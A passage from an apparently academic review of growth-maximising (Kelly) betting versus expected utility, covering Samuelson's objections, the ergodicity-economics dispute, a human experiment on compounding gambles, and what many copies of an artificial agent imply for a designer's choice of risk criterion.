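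The nested measure separates the streams here, but it exaggerates the risk. A crisis has a 90% chance of lasting another day, so the worst fifth of outcomes never includes its end, and the agent values the stream as if the crisis were permanent. In other cases the nested measure doesn't reflect the bunching at all. Suppose a single draw at the start of every ten-day block decides whether all ten days are good or all are bad, with a 10% chance of bad. The worst fifth of blocks still has a mean total of −30, but the nested score is −3 a day, the same as for independent losses. Nested scores depend on when the agent learns of losses, as well as on how large the losses are.

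Rojas and Lee's general definition allows a better choice, which is to assess the risk of the sum of rewards over an interval. A designer could apply CVaR to ten-day totals, which would reveal the crises, but the agent's state would then need to include the running total. The designer would also have to choose the interval's length, and two streams with the same distribution of ten-day totals can still differ in how often one bad spell follows another.

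## Whether a long horizon is a reason to maximise growth

Maximising growth lowers expected wealth, and adding caution lowers it further. Mathematicians have proved that, over a long enough horizon, the policy that grows fastest almost surely ends up with the most wealth. A common defence of maximising growth is that this result leaves an agent with a long future no sensible alternative, but economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether it makes growth the right choice.

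### Getting ahead and staying ahead

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games early, over an unreliable wire. Betting everything each time maximises his expected capital, but if he continues indefinitely he goes broke with probability one. If he stakes the fraction that maximises growth, then with probability one he eventually gets ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm of capital because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money.

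Kelly also stated two limits to his criterion. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. And if his wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected gain. Someone who bets a dollar a week on the coin-toss game gains 5 cents a week on average and has a 99.98% chance of being ahead after 1,000 weeks. Even over this long horizon, he has no reason to maximise the expected logarithm of his wealth, because his winnings don't compound.

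Kelly compared only fixed fractions. Five years later Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, let the growth-maximiser's rival use past results in any way to choose his stakes. He proved that the rival's wealth divided by the growth-maximiser's almost surely converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. The limit is zero if the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity. Thorp (1975) calls such a rival's strategy "essentially different".

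Suppose a rival stakes everything on the first toss of the coin-toss game and the Kelly fraction from then on. If the first toss is heads, he has 150 to the Kelly player's 112.5, and he stays a third ahead forever. If it is tails, he stays a third behind. The ratio of his wealth to the Kelly player's has a mean of exactly 1, as it does in this game for every rival after any number of rounds. But if a rival stakes any other fixed fraction every round, the ratio goes to zero along almost every run.

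Breiman also showed that the growth-maximising policy reaches distant goals in the shortest expected time. To turn 100 into 10,000, an agent needs about 750 rounds on average at the Kelly fraction and about 990 at half that stake. Breiman assumed that the same game repeats independently. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, removed that restriction. In their version, the investor maximises the expected log return given everything known at each step, and market conditions can change.

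None of these theorems establishes how soon the advantage appears. Against an opponent who stakes everything, an agent at the Kelly fraction has a 96% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. Against one who stakes half the Kelly fraction, the chance is only 62% after 100 rounds and 80% after 1,000, and it takes about 3,500 rounds to reach 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* also concludes that the long run can be quite long when risk is high.

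In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly betting but gives a cautionary example. A gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated runs.

| | Full Kelly stakes | Half Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
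| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The unluckiest full-Kelly gambler lost 98% of his money despite 700 favourable bets.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but disagreed that a long horizon is a reason to maximise growth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he concedes that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will end up richer than him with a probability that approaches one as the horizon grows. He objects that the strategy almost certain to finish ahead need not have the highest expected utility.

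His proof, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), uses the power functions that risk-sensitive control applies to wealth. For every such function except the logarithm, the growth-maximising policy is worse than the best policy at every horizon, and it does not become a good approximation to the best policy as the horizon lengthens.

The coin-toss game shows this. The next table gives the value of 100 rounds to four evaluators, from a starting wealth of 100. Each entry is the guaranteed amount that the evaluator would consider as good as playing at that stake.

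| The evaluator maximises the expected value of | Stake 1 | Stake 0.5 | Stake 0.25 (Kelly) | Stake 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 13,150 | 1,181 | 346 | 186 |
| The square root of wealth | 94 | 346 | 254 | 172 |
| The logarithm of wealth | 0.5 | 100 | 186 | 159 |
| −1/wealth | 0.00002 | 8.5 | 100 | 136 |

The first and third rows match the mean and median final wealth, respectively. The first evaluator prefers to stake everything and the third prefers the Kelly fraction. They agree on the probability of every outcome, including the 86% chance that an all-in player loses money, but differ on how much the rare enormous wins should count, which no calculation can settle.

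The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the growth argument. An evaluator who maximises the expected value of −1/wealth is more cautious than the Kelly player. To her, the Kelly fraction is worth exactly 100 after either 100 or 1,000 rounds, the same as not playing. Half the Kelly fraction is worth 136 to her after 100 rounds and about 2,200 after 1,000. The longer horizon therefore strengthens her preference for half the Kelly fraction, even though it raises the chance that the Kelly player finishes ahead of a half-Kelly player from 62% to 80%.

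Her choice is rational. After 100 rounds, the Kelly player has a 14% chance of having lost more than half his money, compared with 2% for someone who stakes half as much. Severe losses become rarer in longer runs, but their weight in her evaluation grows fast enough to cancel that benefit.

Some goals call for a stake that changes with wealth. Suppose an agent needs 200 by the end of round 100 and has no use for more. If it stakes the Kelly fraction in every round, it has a 46% chance of finishing with at least 200. If it stakes the Kelly fraction only until it has 200, the chance rises to about two in three. This agrees with Samuelson's finding that when utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, the best policy is usually riskier than Kelly betting when the agent is poor and less risky when it is rich.

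As the horizon lengthens, the Kelly player becomes almost certain to pass any fixed target, so its disadvantage disappears. For a favourable even-money game, Breiman proved that the Kelly player's chance of reaching a target by the deadline approaches the best possible chance, whatever the target. But for a fixed target of 200, every constant stake between 0 and 0.5 also succeeds with probability approaching one, so there is little reason to prefer the Kelly fraction to nearby fractions for this kind of goal.

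### Final wealth or the rate of growth

Ziemba quotes a distinction by the economist Harry Markowitz that explains much of the disagreement. Samuelson is right if a person's utility is the same function of final wealth however long the game lasts, but the Kelly policy is best in the long run if her utility depends on the growth rate she has achieved.

This works because a run's growth rate becomes more predictable as the number of rounds increases. At the Kelly fraction, the growth rate has a mean of 0.62% a round, and its standard deviation falls from about 1.1 percentage points over 100 rounds to 0.11 over 10,000. With enough rounds, nearly every run of a policy has nearly the same growth rate, so anyone who prefers faster growth will choose the policy with the highest growth rate, whatever their attitude to risk. Final wealth, however, becomes more spread out with every round, because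 small differences in the growth rate compound.

A designer can thus have a good reason to maximise growth over a long horizon, but that reason depends partly on what the designer chooses to value. Markowitz's second case may apply to a fund that a trustee will judge by its annual growth rate, but it does not apply to a fund that must pay a fixed pension on a fixed date.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

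Peters denies that the choice is a matter of taste. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he argues that the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity corresponds physically to pooling and sharing among many entities. A person deciding alone can't share wealth with the copies of herself who had better luck, so their gains should not affect her decision. She will instead experience the growth of her own wealth over time. In 2016, Peters and Gell-Mann had already proposed maximising time-average growth.

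Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, adds that people can abuse the freedom to choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour. Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, also accepted the square root as a utility function. In the coin-toss game, a person who maximises the expected square root of her wealth stakes half of it each round. Her median wealth stays at 100 however long she plays, yet she would value playing 1,000 rounds as highly as receiving 24.8 million for certain. Many people will think she is mistaken about what is going to happen to her, even though she knows the odds.

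Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory involves no claim about what happens over time and does not require parallel universes. It ranks probability distributions, including those for decisions made only once, by a score that nobody has to receive. This reply shows that people can use an expectation without assuming ergodicity. It does not explain why they should choose one utility function over another, which is the question Peters wants to answer from the dynamics.

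They also offer a counterexample to growth as a criterion. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Each round | Divides wealth by 1,000, with certainty | Multiplies wealth by 10, but with probability 1 in 10,000 divides it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Most likely result after three rounds | A thousandth of a cent | $10 million |
| Average change in log₁₀ wealth per round | −3 | About −19 |

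Maximising the expected growth rate selects A, although B has a more than 99.9% chance of making her rich. This is because a very rare loss dominates the average logarithm, much as very rare gains dominate expected wealth when an agent stakes everything.

The example shows that the growth rate should not be used without first asking how many rounds there will be. It does not refute a claim about long horizons, because three rounds are far too few for the disaster to become typical. If B continues, a disaster becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 rounds, and the growth rate then fairly describes what a single person should expect. The logarithm also treats losing 99.9999% of one's wealth as much worse than losing 99.99%, a difference the person may not care about.

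Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximisation with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, she should put a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth in the risky asset. To maximise expected power utility with relative risk aversion η, she should put in (μ − r)/(ησ²). If the safe return is 2%, the expected risky return is 7% and volatility is 20%, the growth-maximiser borrows to invest 125% of her wealth in the risky asset, while an investor with η = 2 invests 62.5%. The two fractions are equal only if η = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

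Toda calls the programme pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions. His own example counts against this. Growth maximisation predicts a particular portfolio, while expected utility theory leaves η free and predicts only that the risky share is proportional to (μ − r)/σ². Testability is also the wrong standard for an objective that a designer gives to an agent, because an objective is not a prediction.

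Toda's other complaint is more serious. He asks how growth maximisation applies to an investor who lives for three periods, receives an income and must decide how much to spend in each. Taken literally, it would have her spend nothing, since spending always slows growth. Under expected utility theory, how much she should spend depends on her preferences. If she plays the coin-toss game, gets logarithmic utility from what she spends each round and discounts utility by a factor of 0.99 per round, she should stake the Kelly fraction and spend 1% of her wealth every round. Her wealth then shrinks by about 0.4% a round in the long run, even though she invests exactly as a growth-maximiser would. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about people who want to spend more while raising children. The same distinction applies to a learning agent, which can be rewarded for the resources it has or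 for what it does with them.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as the older theory of growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology, and that growth maximisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory. The second claim goes further than Toda, who finds that the two theories agree when utility is logarithmic. It has a basis if one takes the infinite limit literally. A gift of a million today then has no effect on a person's long-run growth rate, so a strict growth-maximiser is indifferent to it, whereas anyone whose utility rises with wealth wants it.

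Hulme and colleagues replied to Ford and Kay the same year. Baumann and colleagues rely on the appendix to that reply to show that changes in log wealth are ergodic in the coin-toss game. But Samuelson already accepted what happens in typical runs, so this result can't show that a person should care only about those runs.

Peters makes a more modest claim at the end of his 2019 article, where he calls growth maximisation a null model, a simple starting point with the usual shortcomings of such models. When an agent's designer has stated no attitude to risk, growth maximisation has a clear advantage as a default over maximising expected wealth, because it does not lead almost every copy of the agent to ruin. The dispute is mainly about whether it is more than a default.

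### How people choose when gains compound

On Peters's account, a person who cares about growth should act as though she had linear utility when gains add up and logarithmic utility when they compound. A fixed utility function does not predict this change. A Copenhagen group led by Oliver Hulme tested the prediction in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021).

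Eighteen people took part in both settings. In each, they started with about $150, trained for about an hour and then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles with even odds. In the additive setting, the gambles added or subtracted fixed sums, such as winning $40 or losing $30. In the compounding setting, they added or subtracted fractions of current wealth. For one choice, the first gamble would either double a person's wealth or reduce it by 70%, and the second would either increase it by 30% or reduce it by 20%. The first gamble has the higher expected gain, 15% against 5%, but a person who repeated it would lose about 23% of their wealth per round in the long run, while a person who repeated the second would gain about 2% per round.

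The researchers estimated the curvature of each person's utility function separately for the additive and compounding settings, with 0 for linear and 1 for logarithmic utility. Peters reports that every participant became more cautious when gains compounded. Estimated utility was roughly linear in the additive setting and roughly logarithmic in the compounding one, as the growth account predicts.

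Doctor and colleagues mainly object that the analysis treats each choice as if it stood alone and paid out immediately. In fact, the experimenters drew 10 of the 312 rounds at random at the end of each setting and paid only the final result. They also kept payments between $0 and about $560, so the gains were not purely additive or compounding. Participants could hardly work out how a single choice would affect their payment, especially when gains compounded. People tend to be more cautious when probabilities are unclear or calculations are complex, which could explain the shift without any concern for growth.

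Doctor and colleagues also note that economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory, so another violation would not be evidence for any particular alternative. A stronger test would make the additive setting as hard to calculate as the compounding one and vary the number of rounds that count. Only ten rounds counted in this experiment, so participants had no long run to plan for, and the growth-maximising choice had little time to become almost certain to win. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to how gains accumulate, but it can't show that they do so because of a long horizon, still less that a long horizon should lead designers to maximise growth.

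### One agent or many copies

Unlike a single person, an artificial agent may exist in many copies. In his 2011 article, Peters accepts the expected value in two cases: when it matches what one participant experiences over time, and when many separate participants eventually share their resources. A company that runs many copies of an agent and adds up their results fits the second case if there are enough copies and their luck is independent.

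Suppose a company gives each copy 100 and lets it play ten rounds of the coin-toss game. The table shows the typical average wealth per copy.

| | Full stake | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 59 | 106 |
| 1,000 copies with independent tosses | 163 | 113 |
| 1,000 copies that all share the same tosses | 59 | 106 |

With independent tosses, the company's average at full stake has a standard deviation of only about 11, so it can rely on earning far more than it would at the Kelly fraction. Here the ensemble average is the right measure, and maximising the growth of each copy would waste money. But this holds only if the horizon is short enough for the number of copies. By the earlier estimate, 100 rounds require roughly 13,000 copies, and 1,000 rounds require more than any company could run. A long horizon is therefore a reason for caution even for a company that cares only about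 its total, because almost certainly none of its copies will see the gains it is counting on.

More copies don't make the total less variable. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), asks whether an insurance company reduces its risk by doubling the number of ships it insures. If the company in the example doubles its fleet to 2,000, the standard deviation of its total rises from about 10,800 to 15,300, but falls as a share of the total from 6.6% to 4.7%. This suits a company whose capital grows with its fleet, but the larger fleet may be more dangerous for a company that has to cover any shortfall from a fixed reserve.

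Shared shocks undo the benefit of numbers. Copies of one program often have the same faults and may meet the same market crash or the same storm. Suppose that in some rounds all copies share one toss, and in the others each has its own. Even with infinitely many copies, a fleet that always stakes everything grows in the long run by

(1 − c) ln 1.05 + c × ½ ln 0.9

per round, where c is the share of rounds with a common toss. This is negative once c exceeds 0.48. When every toss is shared, the fleet behaves like one agent with a larger balance, and a thousand copies are no better protected than one.

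It also matters who receives the results. If the 1,000 copies belong to 1,000 customers who don't share their gains, each customer has a single run, and a high average doesn't help those who lose. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. A policy can have a high average return because half of all journeys are very fast, even though the other half end in a crash. Only the manufacturer can average over journeys, so a designer who acts for the passenger should use a criterion that reflects a single run. How cautious that criterion should be remains a choice.

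A crash can be a permanent loss for a delivery robot but not for its owner. The robot should take the safe route if nobody can replace it and its horizon is long enough. But suppose the owner can replace a wrecked robot at once. The direct route then earns 8.91 points a step before replacement costs, against 4 on the safe route, and the owner buys a new robot once every 1,000 steps on average. If a robot costs less than 4,910 points, the owner does better with the direct route, however long the fleet operates. If the crash might also injure a pedestrian, buying another robot can't undo the injury.
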